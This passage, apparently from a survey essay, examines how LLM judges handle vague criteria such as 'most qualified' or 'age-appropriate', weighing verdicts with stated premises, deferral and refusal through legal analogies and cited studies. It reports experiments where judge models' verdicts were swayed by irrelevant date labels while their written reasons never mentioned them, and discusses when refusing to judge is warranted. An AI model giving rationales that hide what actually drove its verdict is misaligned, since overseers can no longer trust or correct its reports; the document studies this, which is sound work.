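Pan and colleagues measured how many cases would remain undecided if a judge gave only supported verdicts. They used HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared AI models on task performance, communication style, interaction, and trust and safety, and also named an overall winner. No LLM judged the comparisons, so LLM scoring errors could not affect the results. A program declared a winner only if one model was better on at least one criterion and worse on none.

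This rule decided 78% of 30,425 comparisons without assuming anything about how to trade one criterion against another. The other 22% were conflicts between criteria or ties on all four. Among the decided comparisons where the person had named an overall winner, the program contradicted them 0.9% of the time. Other tasks may well produce more conflicts. Someone who enjoys talking to a chatbot may favour it on every criterion, whereas experience and writing skill are less likely to go together.

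The program then received the declared premise that each criterion has a weight between 0.20 and 0.40. If three criteria favour A and one favours B, A's lead is at least 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, so A wins. If two favour A, one favours B and one is tied, A's lead can shrink to 0.40 − 0.40 = 0, so the comparison stays undecided. With this premise, the program decided 756 more comparisons, or 2.5% of the total, and got 3.9% of them wrong. That error rate is over four times the rate for the original 78%, and almost a fifth of all comparisons were still undecided.

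A premise can also reserve particular cases for people. Pan and colleagues tried a version that gave safety a weight of up to 0.55, which left undecided the 238 comparisons where safety alone favoured the other side. The share of comparisons it decided was 0.8 points lower than with the first premise, and it made 14 fewer errors.

Some requesters need a verdict on nearly everything, but they can still choose which verdicts a person should check. When the program picked whichever side won on more criteria, it decided 88% of the comparisons and made 487 errors. The 8.3% of these verdicts that did not follow from the 0.20–0.40 premise contained 54% of the errors. Statistical models trained to predict errors caught about as many when they flagged the same number of verdicts for review. Nobody tested whether reviewers would have corrected the mistakes.

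Asking about trade-offs also increased coverage somewhat. The experiment that inferred people's weights from their early choices treated each choice as the answer to a question like "Which of these two do you prefer?" It allowed up to four questions per person, and the table compares that limit with others on the same 4,847 comparisons.

| Maximum questions per person | Answers used | Comparisons added | Errors where the person had a preference |
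|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 62 | 5 of 61 |
| 2 | 117 | 92 | 12 of 89 |
| 4 | 180 | 110 | 16 of 106 |
| 8 | 225 | 98 | 16 of 95 |

The limit of four added 2.3 points of coverage. The program was wrong on 15.1% of the added cases, against 0.7% of comparisons that needed no weights. Whether this is good enough depends on the stakes. With *d* = 0.5, verdicts that are right 85% of the time are clearly worth giving if the penalty for an error is 4, and stop being worth giving when it reaches about 9. "Right" has a clear meaning here because the program's verdict is checked against the choice of the person whose weights it estimated.

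The first question per person was the most valuable, and going from four questions to eight lost 12 decisions. More answers normally narrow the possible weights and settle more cases. But if no weighting fits all of someone's answers, the program discards what it has learned about them, and this happened to twice as many people with eight questions as with four. These people may have been inconsistent or followed a rule that isn't a weighted sum. The program also used the earliest conflicts in the data as its questions, and a judge that chose questions for what they would reveal might do better.

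### Delay, scale and needless questions

Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that escalation is too slow for platforms to use in more than a tiny fraction of moderation decisions. If a judge deferred 22% of a million cases, people would have to read 220,000 of them.

Sending hard cases to a stronger model first is cheaper. With a target of 80% agreement, a version of Jung and colleagues' system cost about a fifth as much as using GPT-4 for everything, though it left 22% of the pairs unjudged. A stronger model helps with cases that are hard to assess, but it doesn't know how the employer weighs different considerations either.

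A better reply is to ask about kinds of cases. In HUMAINE, each of the four criteria favours A, B or neither, which gives 3⁴ = 81 possible patterns. Fifty of them contain a conflict, or 25 if swapping A and B makes no difference. A requester who answered 25 questions such as "Does better style outweigh worse safety?" would cover every conflict in the dataset, however large it grew. This treats a slight advantage like a big one, so some cases would still need a closer look. The answers can go into the written policy. Willner thinks human moderators can only work with about five or six pages of rules, but models can handle much longer documents.

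Delay is a bigger problem in moderation than in hiring. While a post waits for review, the platform either shows it or hides it, so deferring still involves a decision. The platform can choose a default in advance, such as leaving posts up unless they might lead to physical harm. In less urgent work, the judge can finish the clear cases while it waits for an answer about the others.

A judge should ask what a vague word means only if different answers would lead to different actions. Most words are vague in some cases, and a judge that asked about all of them would be too annoying to use. If an employer has one interview slot, the judge needs to ask how much experience counts, because the answer decides whether Ortiz or Brandt gets it. If there are two slots, it doesn't need to ask, because both candidates will get an interview whatever the answer.

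Sometimes the requester would rather not answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that diplomats deliberately leave clauses open so that states with different interests can sign them. A school board may have agreed to buy only "appropriate" books because nobody defined the word, and a model that asks for a definition could restart the argument. If the model decided by itself, it would also be choosing a meaning, and the board might not notice until the books were gone. The model would probably do better to refer individual books to the board than to ask a general question. The board could then decide on each book and leave the larger question open, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe judges doing when they decide only the dispute in front of them.

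## The case for giving a verdict and stating the judgement calls in it

An LLM judge that can't make its criterion precise could still give a verdict, along with the premise that decided it. Courts do something similar when a statute is unclear. A judge generally can't ask parliament what it meant, but still has to decide the case. The judge picks a reading, applies it and gives reasons, so the losing side can see which reading decided the case and appeal against it.

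This approach also suits standards that people can apply but not write down. The magazine editor picks stories well but cannot say how, and Sadler thinks experienced teachers judge essays in much the same way. A model that has learned what good prose looks like from a huge number of examples may have some of this ability too, and might lose part of it if it could only use a checklist.

### Why rules run out

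The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explains why applying rules takes judgement in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. In one of his examples, a rule banning vehicles from a park clearly covers cars but leaves open whether a child's electric toy car counts. Hart calls this feature of general language "open texture".

A rule can leave a case undecided partly because its makers can't foresee every case, and partly because their aim is incomplete. The makers of a rule against vehicles in a park wanted quiet and were willing to exclude cars to get it, but they never considered whether to give up a little quiet for children with toy cars. A judge who looks for their intention about toy cars will find none, so somebody has to make what Hart calls a "choice between open alternatives".

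An employer who never thought about how much experience should count is in the same position as the people who wrote the park rule. Hart argues that rules for interpreting a rule help only up to a point, because they use general words too. Rubrics have the same problem, as the whaling museum's "inclusive" exhibition showed.

Hart uses "formalism" for an attitude to rules that disguises and tries to minimize this choice, for example by treating a few features of the clear cases as the test for every case. This makes decisions more predictable, but it also settles cases that nobody has thought about.

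He doesn't reject detailed rules. A rule against killing works well because very few other facts about a killing matter as much as the fact that someone was killed. Detailed rules work less well for "reasonable care" because nobody could list every exception in advance. Drivers should usually stop, look and listen where they expect traffic, for example, but perhaps not when a passenger is bleeding to death. The law therefore states a general standard and leaves courts to work out what it requires in each case. "Most qualified" is more like reasonable care, whereas "holds a current nursing licence" is more like the rule against killing.

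### Weak and strong discretion

In *The Model of Rules*, Hart's critic Dworkin (1967) distinguished a weak sense of "discretion" from a strong one. A sergeant told to take the five most experienced soldiers on patrol has weak discretion, because applying the order's standard takes judgement. A sergeant told to take any five has strong discretion, because the order sets no standard, though people can still criticize a stupid or spiteful choice.

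Dworkin thought that judges have only weak discretion, even in hard cases, because principles such as "nobody should profit from their own wrong" still bind them when no rule settles the case. In his later work he held that there is almost always a right answer, even if lawyers can't agree on it. Hart thought that the law sometimes has no answer until a judge chooses one. Shiner argues that Dworkin's attack on Hart fails, but adds that Hart's own metaphors helped provoke it.

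An LLM judge doesn't have to settle this dispute, because both kinds of discretion come up in its work. "Most qualified" looks like the first sergeant's order. If the job advert describes the work as mostly report writing, the judge can argue that the criterion, properly understood, favours Brandt. If nothing in the request bears on the weights, the judge has strong discretion over them and should say that it simply picked some. The employer needs to know the premise in both cases, to dispute the argument in the first or to substitute a different weight in the second.

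### What stated reasons make possible

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* (2002) discusses the English case of Lawrence Burr, who put iron wheels on a chicken coop and towed it down a road behind his tractor. The law required vehicles to have pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they didn't think a chicken coop was a vehicle. The appeal court disagreed. The Lord Chief Justice explained that the rule was partly meant to protect road surfaces and covered anything on wheels that a motor vehicle was pulling.

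A critic can argue with that explanation, for instance by replying that a criminal law should punish only what it unequivocally covers. The explanation also helps later judges. If another statute taxed "vehicles", a court could see that a reason about road surfaces might not apply. The magistrates' reasons have not survived, so the ones in the encyclopedia article are guesses.

English public authorities have no general common-law duty to give reasons, according to the Law Gazette, though fairness sometimes requires it. Lord Brown gave the leading statement of what counts as adequate reasons in a planning case, the House of Lords' *South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter* (2004). The reasons can be brief, but they must let the reader understand why the matter was decided as it was and how the "principal important controversial issues" were resolved. Mashaw (2012) describes a right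 to reasons as a common and important feature of administrative law in the European Union and the United States.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to the people and models that label training data. In one example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One reply tells the user to see a doctor immediately and mentions a possible brain tumour, while another says to relax and get some sleep. Which is better depends on whether accuracy and expert help matter more than keeping the user calm. If the annotator records only which reply was better, nobody can tell how they weighed these considerations.

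Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that developers can't avoid judgement calls by writing more principles. If two principles conflict, or none clearly applies, somebody has to make a further judgement. The finished dataset may then look faithful to the principles even though that judgement didn't come from them. Razeghi recommends recording why one principle overrode another, much as a judge does in a written opinion.

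The comparison with courts has limits. Buyl and colleagues note that precedents develop slowly, which leaves time to review and correct them. An LLM judge's choices take effect everywhere at once, and nobody can appeal them unless someone sets up a way to do so. Stating the premise behind a verdict doesn't provide an appeal, but it lets any reviewer check that premise.

### What a good disclosure contains

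A useful disclosure answers four questions:

- Which reading or weighting did the judge use?
- What is the most plausible rival?
- Would the verdict change under the rival?
- Which missing facts could change it?

Suppose Fox's question, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", comes with a description of a museum's plan to replace its heating and cooling system, which will protect the collection and make the galleries more comfortable for visitors. A model might simply answer "Yes." With a disclosure, the same verdict would look like this:

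> Yes, if "relate at all" covers anything that helps a museum serve a wider public, which is how I read it. The answer is no if the project itself has to promote the inclusion of some group or be about such a group. The description doesn't say whether the work also improves access for disabled visitors, which could matter on the narrower reading.

The bare "yes" looks like a finding about the museum, but the longer reply shows that it depends almost entirely on a premise that would cover nearly every museum grant in the spreadsheet. McDonald could have rejected that premise in seconds. A model that has to write it down might also notice the problem and change its answer to "no". That would be right, because Fox was using the question to single out some grants, so he almost certainly didn't mean it in a way that covers nearly all of them.

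For the Colfax film, both readings are reasonable, and stating them would at least have shown Fox and McDonald what they disagreed about.

When the criterion involves weights, it is most useful to report the weight at which the verdict changes. "Ortiz if experience counts for more than 40%, Brandt if it counts for less" is better than "Ortiz, with experience at 60%", because the employer can compare the 40% threshold with the weight they would give experience, without recalculating. The judge can add that Hale loses at every weight.

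Lord Brown's phrase about the principal controversial issues is a good guide to what to leave out. As with clarifying questions, the judge should bring up a rival reading only if the requester might plausibly hold it and it would change the verdict. For the plastics history, "No, on any reading I considered" is enough. A general warning that "DEI is subjective and people may disagree" doesn't help anyone tell the plastics history from the Colfax film, because it is equally true of both.

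### When the format allows only a label

Software that counts verdicts needs a plain "yes" or "no", but it can store the disclosure separately. Some judge prompts already do something like this. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, had their judges return two fields, the number of the better response and a short reason for choosing it. A single "reason" field invites the model to argue for its choice, though, so the disclosure needs more specific fields. The museum's record might look like this:

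| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Reading used | Anything that helps a museum serve a wider public counts |
| Rival reading | The project must promote the inclusion of a group, or be about one |
| Verdict under the rival | No |
| Missing fact | Whether the work improves access for disabled visitors |
| Verdict | Yes |

The program that counts the answers reads only the last field, which holds the verdict. The verdict comes last because a language model writes its output in order. If the model wrote the verdict first, it could choose a premise to suit that verdict when it filled in the other fields.

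In a large batch, the model can state the two readings once at the top, then give only the verdict under each reading and any missing fact for each record. If the system accepts only a single label, the model can't disclose its judgement calls, and the system's builders have to add a field or a log.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A model may give a respectable reason for a verdict it reached for some other reason. Marioriyad and colleagues tested this by adding irrelevant labels to pairs of answers to factual questions. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when they labelled it 2025 and the other 1950, and 42% of the time when they swapped the labels. In its written reasons, it never mentioned the dates and instead praised qualities like clarity and completeness.

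*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, tested six models from 2024 and 2025. In the most extreme case, swapping the dates on pairs of short stories changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first story by 71 percentage points, and the model never mentioned the dates. Two models did often mention the dates when judging factual answers, but the dates still moved their verdicts by more than 30 points, so admitting an influence evidently doesn't remove it. Newer models may be less easily swayed, but it would be unwise to assume that the reasons they give are complete.

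Requiring evidence before the verdict seems to help. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five small open models pairs of summaries with false author labels, then revealed the true ones. In most experiments, the two summaries were paraphrases of each other, so only the labels really differed. With an ordinary prompt, the models changed 76–85% of their verdicts after the correction. Asking them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first made little difference. But when they had to write notes with quotations, and then score the summaries from those notes, which they could not change, they reversed only 5–22% of their verdicts. The experiments covered only summaries, and the paper reports no confidence intervals, but the differences are large.

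The better reply to the objection is that anyone can check a declared premise against the verdict. If the judge says it chose Ortiz with experience weighted at 60%, readers can calculate that Ortiz scores 7.4 and Brandt 6.4. If it chose Ortiz but declared a weight of 30%, the totals would be 6.2 and 6.7, so the verdict wouldn't follow. In the museum case, someone can give another judge the description and the declared reading, but not the original verdict, and see whether it also answers "yes". This check is less exact than arithmetic because the second judge can make mistakes too.

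A reader should also recompute the claim about what would change the verdict. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had 20 models explain why a request had failed under rules that a program could apply exactly. In one case, a family was refused public housing because its assets were above the limit and it owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to exclude it. Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the assets. Its explanation was true, but a family that reduced its assets and applied again would be refused again.

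In 37% of the 17,859 explanations that fully covered at least one true reason, changing the cited facts could not have reversed the decision. The strongest models did much better, naming facts that could reverse it in 92–99% of the refusals with several reasons. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct could not reveal this gap, but rerunning the rules with the cited facts changed did. A statement in an LLM judge's output that "the verdict would change if writing counted for more" needs the same test, which means rerunning the judgement with more weight on writing.

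Recomputing shows that a premise is enough to produce the verdict, but not that the judge reached the verdict that way. A judge that favoured Ortiz because of the name could look for a weight that makes Ortiz win. Applying the premise to other cases can expose some of this. On the museum's broad reading, the Texas reading programme for veterans would have to count too, so a judge that excludes it has either made a mistake or used a different premise. Setting the weight before anyone opens the applications is safer still, and makes the disclosure a very short rubric.

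*Chenery Unmasked* explains that under the US Supreme Court's decision in *SEC v. Chenery*, a court can uphold an agency's discretionary decision only on the grounds the agency acted on, not on a justification devised during the lawsuit. The article criticizes the rule as too rigid because later reasons are sometimes sensible. The case for applying it to LLM judges is stronger, because a model that has to defend a verdict months later usually has no memory of reaching it and can only write a new justification that fits. The model therefore has to record its premise with the verdict.

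### What readers do with a disclosure

Disclosures could also backfire if readers skip them, or take a careful-sounding explanation as a sign that the verdict is right. Experiments on AI answers give some reason to worry. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes a large preregistered experiment in which explanations made people rely more on correct and incorrect answers alike. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared two aids for checking AI answers against a document: the model's explanation and passages retrieved from the document. Both made checking faster without making it less accurate, but the explanation increased people's reliance on the AI, while the passages reduced it.

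These explanations mostly supported the answer, whereas a good disclosure also includes what would make the verdict wrong. Readers seem to notice such information. In the preregistered experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained an inconsistency. Studies reviewed in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) also found that people can rely less on a model that expresses uncertainty. But none of these experiments tested a statement like "yes on this reading, no on that one", so its effect on readers is uncertain.

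How the system presents the disclosure probably matters. It could ask the employer whether experience should count for more than 40% before it shows which applicant won. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, because it makes people think before they accept an answer. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), it may reduce overreliance but takes more effort. That effort is reasonable for one appointment but not for 1,162 grants.

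With that many cases, disclosures can be useful even if nobody reads most of them. If each record includes the verdict under the rival reading, a program can find the records where the two verdicts differ and send only those to McDonald, sorted by the reading they depend on.

Applicants who lose a job or a grant, and their lawyers, have a much stronger motive to read the reasons than the requester does. Even ChatGPT's one-line rationales, though poor, gave the plaintiffs' lawyers something to show McDonald.

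## The case for declining to give a verdict

One argument for declining to give a verdict is that some terms are useful partly because nobody has settled what they mean. People who disagree about what makes a teacher "qualified" can still use the word, and by arguing over it they work out what they want from teachers. If a model answers "yes" or "no", its answer looks like an established fact, and the argument may stop.

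### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one of several legitimate interpretations of a term, bypassing the ways people normally deliberate over, negotiate and contest its meaning. Cases where the context makes one sense clearly correct, like "bank" in a sentence about rivers, don't count.

They sort the possible harms into three levels. The first is process, meaning what people lose when they don't do the interpreting themselves. Before rankings dominated the choice of a US law school, applicants decided what "best" meant to them as they read about schools and visited them. A ranking lets applicants skip that step, and a model that names the best candidate for a job lets an employer skip it too.

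The output also hides the model's judgment calls from the user. The user never sees the other readings of the criterion, borderline cases get the same definite label as clear ones, and the model's standard replaces the user's while appearing neutral.

At the third level, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the ecosystem, many verdicts together change how people use the word. If researchers have a model label posts as "toxic", the model's reading of the word becomes the ground truth in their dataset, and later studies inherit it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite an experiment in which judge models disagreed about what counts as "humanity's benefit" in 85% of scenarios, but they argue that unanimity might be worse, because it would hide the fact that reasonable people disagree.

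People settle vague terms all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry more when a model does it, partly because a model affects far more cases and, unlike a court, typically gives people no way to object. They also think that people tend to argue with a colleague's opinion but accept a model's polished answer as final.

They object to such a verdict only when picking a reading leads to one of the harms on their list. Models often have to pick one to be useful. Most of their remedies are also milder than refusal, such as listing several readings or asking a question. They give a reason to refuse sometimes but don't specify when.

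### The library books

One of their examples is Mason City, an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT to comply with a law on library books. The law, passed in May 2023, requires school libraries to be "age-appropriate" and bans any book with "descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act". Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that the district screened its entire catalogue, but it checked only a shortlist. According to Popular Science's *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books* (2023), administrators listed commonly challenged books, dropped those challenged for reasons other than sex, and kept the titles their libraries owned. An administrator told Fox News that this left just over 40 books. For each one, the district asked ChatGPT, "Does [book] contain a description of a sex act?" The answer was yes for 19, including *Beloved* and *The Handmaid's Tale*, and the district removed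 them.

Bridgette Exman, the assistant superintendent, told Popular Science that "age-appropriate" was "pretty subjective" but that the test about sex acts was more objective. The law's wording supports her, since the Iowa Code (2024) lists six specific kinds of sexual contact under *Sex act*. Publishers and authors who challenged the law complained that it forced librarians into judgement calls. In *Penguin Random House v. Robbins* (2026), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, called the restrictions "neither amorphous nor unreasonable" and lifted a temporary block on them, though the case continues. But the district left the law's definition of a sex act out of its question to ChatGPT.

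The answers were also unstable. Hagy (2023), in *The Iowa school superintendent who used ChatGPT to ban books*, reports that Insider asked essentially the district's question three times and got contradictory answers. When Popular Science asked a different question, whether the 19 books contained "explicit or sexual scenes", ChatGPT put only four in that category, though that difference isn't necessarily an error. Much of this looks like a problem of evidence. ChatGPT was working from titles, while anyone with a copy of *The Kite Runner* can check whether it describes a sexual assault.

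The Bible, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call a classic borderline case, is a better example of ambiguity collapse. The six categories specify which kinds of contact count, but not how plainly a passage has to describe them. From "Adam knew Eve his wife", the reader learns only that two people had sex. A "yes" or "no" hides that difficulty, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues would prefer a short explanation of the reasons for each answer.

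### The trampoline

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' other example is an insurance dispute. James Snell, a landscaper in Alabama, sank a trampoline into a client's garden. A girl was injured on it, her father sued, and Snell's insurer refused to defend him because his policy covered only "landscaping". Gur-Arieh and colleagues say the case depended on whether installing the trampoline counted as landscaping. The lower court did rely on that question, but Branch (2024), writing for the appeal court in *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, said the court "need not resolve" it. Snell had stated on his insurance application that he did not build or put up recreational equipment, so he would lose even if the judges treated "landscaping" as ambiguous and read it in his favour.

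The chatbots appear only in a separate opinion by Newsom (2024), another judge on the panel, who had spent hours on the word before the court found a way to decide the case without defining it. The dictionaries he checked gave conflicting definitions. When he looked at photographs of the trampoline, he felt that it wasn't landscaping but couldn't explain why. So he had a clerk ask ChatGPT, which answered that it "can be considered a part of landscaping". Google's Bard replied that there was no right or wrong answer and gave a table, according to which the trampoline counted if landscaping meant any change to the visible features of land, but not if it meant planting and tending vegetation.

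Bard's reply is more useful to a court because courts commonly read ambiguous insurance terms in the customer's favour. The existence of two reasonable readings can therefore decide a case, and a plain "yes" doesn't show that there are two. But the table was incomplete. One of Newsom's dictionaries defined landscaping as improving an area's appearance, such as by changing its contours or adding ornamental features. Snell's clients had wanted the trampoline at ground level partly because it would look better, so he had a decent argument under that definition.

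Newsom later thought he should have asked only what "landscaping" ordinarily means and left its application to the judges. He also published every query and answer, and conceded that judges "seldom 'show their work'" when they choose one dictionary definition over another. The contrast between opaque models and accountable courts is therefore weaker than Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest, although a losing party can appeal a judge's choice.

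### What courts do with vague laws

American courts sometimes refuse to apply a criterion because it is too vague. The Congressional Research Service explains in *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025) that a criminal law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it prohibits and must not encourage arbitrary or discriminatory enforcement. The Supreme Court considers the second requirement more important. Without minimal guidelines from the legislature, police, prosecutors and juries can follow their own preferences. Courts have struck down a ban on loitering, defined as remaining "in any one place with no apparent purpose". They have also struck down a rule that people stopped by police must show "credible and reliable" identification, which might have survived if it had listed acceptable documents.

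Courts use the doctrine sparingly. They look first for a narrower reading that would save the law, and they don't void a law just because some marginal cases are hard. Usually they ask only whether the law is too vague for the facts of the case. One court found a ban on conduct that "interferes with" the use of a campground too vague to apply to someone sitting nude outside a tent. The ban could still apply to, say, a camper who blocks the road. Rice adds in *Reforming Variable Vagueness* that a court must first determine how strict to be, which depends partly on the kind of law, since criminal laws have to be more precise than civil ones.

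Much of this applies to models. Suppose a tenant-screening service tells a model to flag "undesirable" applicants. The model is like a police officer enforcing the loitering ban, because the instruction contains no standard and the model has to supply one. Applying its own standard consistently would make the results more predictable, but nobody with authority would have chosen that standard. Like the courts, the model can try a narrower reading first and decline to judge only the cases that remain open. It should also be stricter about vagueness when a verdict can leave someone without a home.

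Fair notice applies less well here, since it matters most to people who can adjust their behaviour to a rule. Platform users can do that, and if a platform bans anything "harmful", they may hold back things it would have allowed. Middle Tennessee State University lists this chilling of lawful speech as a further reason for the doctrine. But Toni Morrison wrote *Beloved* decades before the 2023 Iowa law and could not have adjusted the book to it, and a student who asks which of two drafts is better isn't applying a rule to anyone.

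The analogy fails because a model's refusal doesn't prevent the decision. When a court voids a criminal law, the state can no longer punish people under it. But when a model refuses to call a tenant undesirable, somebody still has to decide who gets the flat, and the screening service can ask another model.

### When refusal beats deferral

We can add refusal to the earlier comparison of answering and deferring. As before, a right verdict scores 1, the model is right with probability *p*, and a person it consults is right with probability *q*, but consulting them subtracts *k* from the score. A verdict is right if whoever is entitled to define the term would give it.

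Suppose a wrong verdict does harm *h* unless someone catches and reverses it in time, which happens to a share *s* of wrong verdicts. The average penalty for an error is then *c* = *h*(1 − *s*). Refusing costs *r*, the price of going without a verdict. The three responses are worth:

- *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) for a verdict
- *q* − *c*(1 − *q*) − *k* for deferral
- −*r* for refusal

The table sets *p* = 0.6, *k* = 0.5 and *r* = 1.

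| Situation | *h* | *s* | *q* | Verdict | Deferral | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, and someone can define the term | 9 | 0 | 0.95 | −3.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| High stakes, and nobody can define it | 9 | 0 | 0.6 | −3.00 | −3.50 | −1.00 |
| High stakes, nobody can define it, but most errors get reversed | 9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.24 | −0.26 | −1.00 |
| Low stakes, and nobody can define it | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.20 | −0.30 | −1.00 |

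Refusal is best only in the second row. The case for it is therefore strongest when four conditions hold together:

- **The verdict could seriously harm a third party.** Requesters can accept a risk to themselves, but an applicant for a flat never agreed to be judged by an undefined word.
- **Nobody who could define the term is available.** Passing the case to someone who knows no more than the model adds cost and delay without making the verdict any better.
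- **The person affected cannot appeal.**
- **The format leaves no room to state a premise.**

The last two conditions keep *s* low. A requester who sees the premise can reject it before acting, and an applicant who can appeal may get a bad decision reversed. If either safeguard works well, a verdict on a declared premise is often better than none.

Neither of the two examples meets all four conditions. Mason City could have pasted the state's definition into its prompt, and ChatGPT could have qualified its answers. There was also an informal kind of appeal, since the district put *Friday Night Lights* back after The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported its removal. The trampoline question came from a court, which had the power to settle the word's meaning in the policy.

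The tenant-screening service would meet the conditions for declining if it accepted only "yes" or "no", rejected people automatically without telling them why, and had nobody available who knew what "undesirable" meant. Even then, the software needs a way to record a refusal. A blank answer won't work if the software reads it as "no", which clears the applicant, or as "yes", which rejects them. The model may have to return an error that stops the batch instead.

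### Objections to refusing

A refusal withholds help from people who may badly need it. *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban* (Pendharkar, 2023) reports that the Mason City school district had a legal duty to meet and that its superintendent, Pat Hamilton, complained of getting no guidance from the state. Administrators didn't think they could review every book before the school year began.

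But a model can decline to give a verdict and still do most of the review. If the district had supplied the text of each book, a model could have quoted the passages that might count, matched them to the six categories and marked the clear cases. For a borderline passage, it could have explained how the answer depends on what "description" means. A librarian would then have had a few pages to read for each book. Exman told Fox News that ChatGPT would not make the final decision and that she expected to read five or six books instead of thousands, so a list of passages would arguably have been closer to what she wanted than a "yes". Similarly, a model screening tenants could report that an applicant missed two rent payments in 2024 without calling the applicant undesirable.

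A requester who is refused may also turn to a worse judge. Suppose that, in the second row of the table, the requester uses a cruder tool that is right half the time. The result is worth 0.5 − 9 × 0.5 = −4, which is worse than the −3 from the model's own verdict. If a share *f* of requesters do this and the rest go without a verdict, refusing is worth −1 − 3*f* on average, which is better than answering only if *f* is below two-thirds.

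The model usually can't tell what a requester will do next. Mason City had a procedure for referring disputed books to a committee but didn't use it. Hamilton checked ChatGPT's list against BookLooks, a website where parents review books. If ChatGPT had refused, the district might have gone to the committee or relied on the website alone. Pendharkar quotes Hamilton explaining that keeping a book on the committee's advice could still have broken the law. Giving the readings along with the refusal helps a little, because whoever decides next can see what is in dispute, but they may ignore the readings.

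The most awkward objection is that refusal can be a covert value judgement. A model that will judge whether a book is "racist" but not whether it is "unpatriotic" has taken a position on which word is contested. Refusing also favours whatever happens by default, such as a post staying up or a book staying on the shelf. A written test for when to refuse doesn't guarantee principled refusals. Johnson (2023) argues that the Supreme Court's stated concerns in vagueness cases, fair notice and arbitrary enforcement, hardly explain how it has decided them.

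Giving a verdict has the same problem, since it also requires a view about whether the term is settled enough to apply. An outsider can also check three of the four conditions without an opinion on racism or patriotism: whether anyone can define the term, whether there is an appeal, and whether the format allows a premise. Courts have public doctrines for postponing a decision. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention ripeness, which lets a court wait until a dispute has developed further. A developer could likewise publish its model's conditions for refusing, and have the model state which one applies and what will happen by default.

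## Does writing the criterion down produce better verdicts?

The case for rubrics depends on the factual claim that a judge gives better verdicts with a written rubric than without one. Verdicts can be better in three ways. They can be more consistent, so that different judges agree about the same case. They can be more faithful to the rubric, so that the overall verdict follows from the checks the judge was supposed to apply. And they can more closely match the quality the requester had in mind.

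A rubric can achieve the first two without the third. Suppose an employer's rubric for "most qualified" counts only years of experience. Every judge will pick Ortiz for the stated reason, but if the employer needed someone whose reports people can follow, they will all be wrong. Consistency is the easiest of the three to measure because it doesn't require asking anyone what they meant by the criterion.

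### Consistency

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested 56 rules adapted from the constitution Anthropic published for its model Claude in 2023. Five open models judged whether the replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, including the one about "humanity's benefit" that Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite, the figure was above 85%.

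They measured disagreement with entropy. If a share *p* of the judges marks a reply as compliant, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). It is 0 when the judges are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. A four-to-one split gives 0.72.

One remedy they tested is interpretive guidance, which tells every judge how to read a rule without changing the rule itself. They wrote twelve reading strategies based on the ones courts use, such as a narrow reading that sticks to the text and a broad one that follows the rule's purpose. They tested these on the five rules that divided the panel most, using 5,000 conversations that included the first 1,000. Judges disagreed less with almost any of the strategies than without guidance, but the effect varied by rule. Many strategies reduced disagreement about whether a reply makes unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did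 so for "humanity's benefit". That seems natural, since a judge told to read the phrase broadly still doesn't know what would benefit humanity.

The other remedy, rule refinement, changes the wording of the rule. In this experiment, a single model judged each conversation twelve times, once under each strategy, so the entropy measures how much the verdict depends on how the rule is interpreted. A second model was given three conversations on which the twelve verdicts disagreed and proposed ten new wordings. The system kept the wording that produced the least disagreement and repeated the process until the improvement fell below 0.01. In an alternative version, the second model was trained by reinforcement learning to write the revisions, with a penalty for straying far from the original text. The table gives the average entropy on 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting.

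| Rule, in short | Original wording | Best revision |
|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation and property | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large drops, but the new wording of the first rule suggests that weakening a rule can produce them. The original required the model to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, while the revision requires it not to "promote or condone" them. A cake recipe clearly complies with the revision, but whether it complies with the original depends on how literally the judge reads the rule. Most chatbot conversations have nothing to do with torture or slavery, so this difference probably explains much of the improvement. In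 the rare conversation where the rule matters, such as a neutral answer about the history of slavery, the revision produces agreement by dropping the duty to object. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments may still not be what the rulemaker intended.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether this kind of rewriting also brings judges' scores closer to human ratings. Five judge models scored news summaries, medical conversations and chatbot replies that people had already rated. An editor model split each rubric into clauses and rewrote the ones the judges disagreed about most. As a control, the same editor rewrote an equal number of the other clauses.

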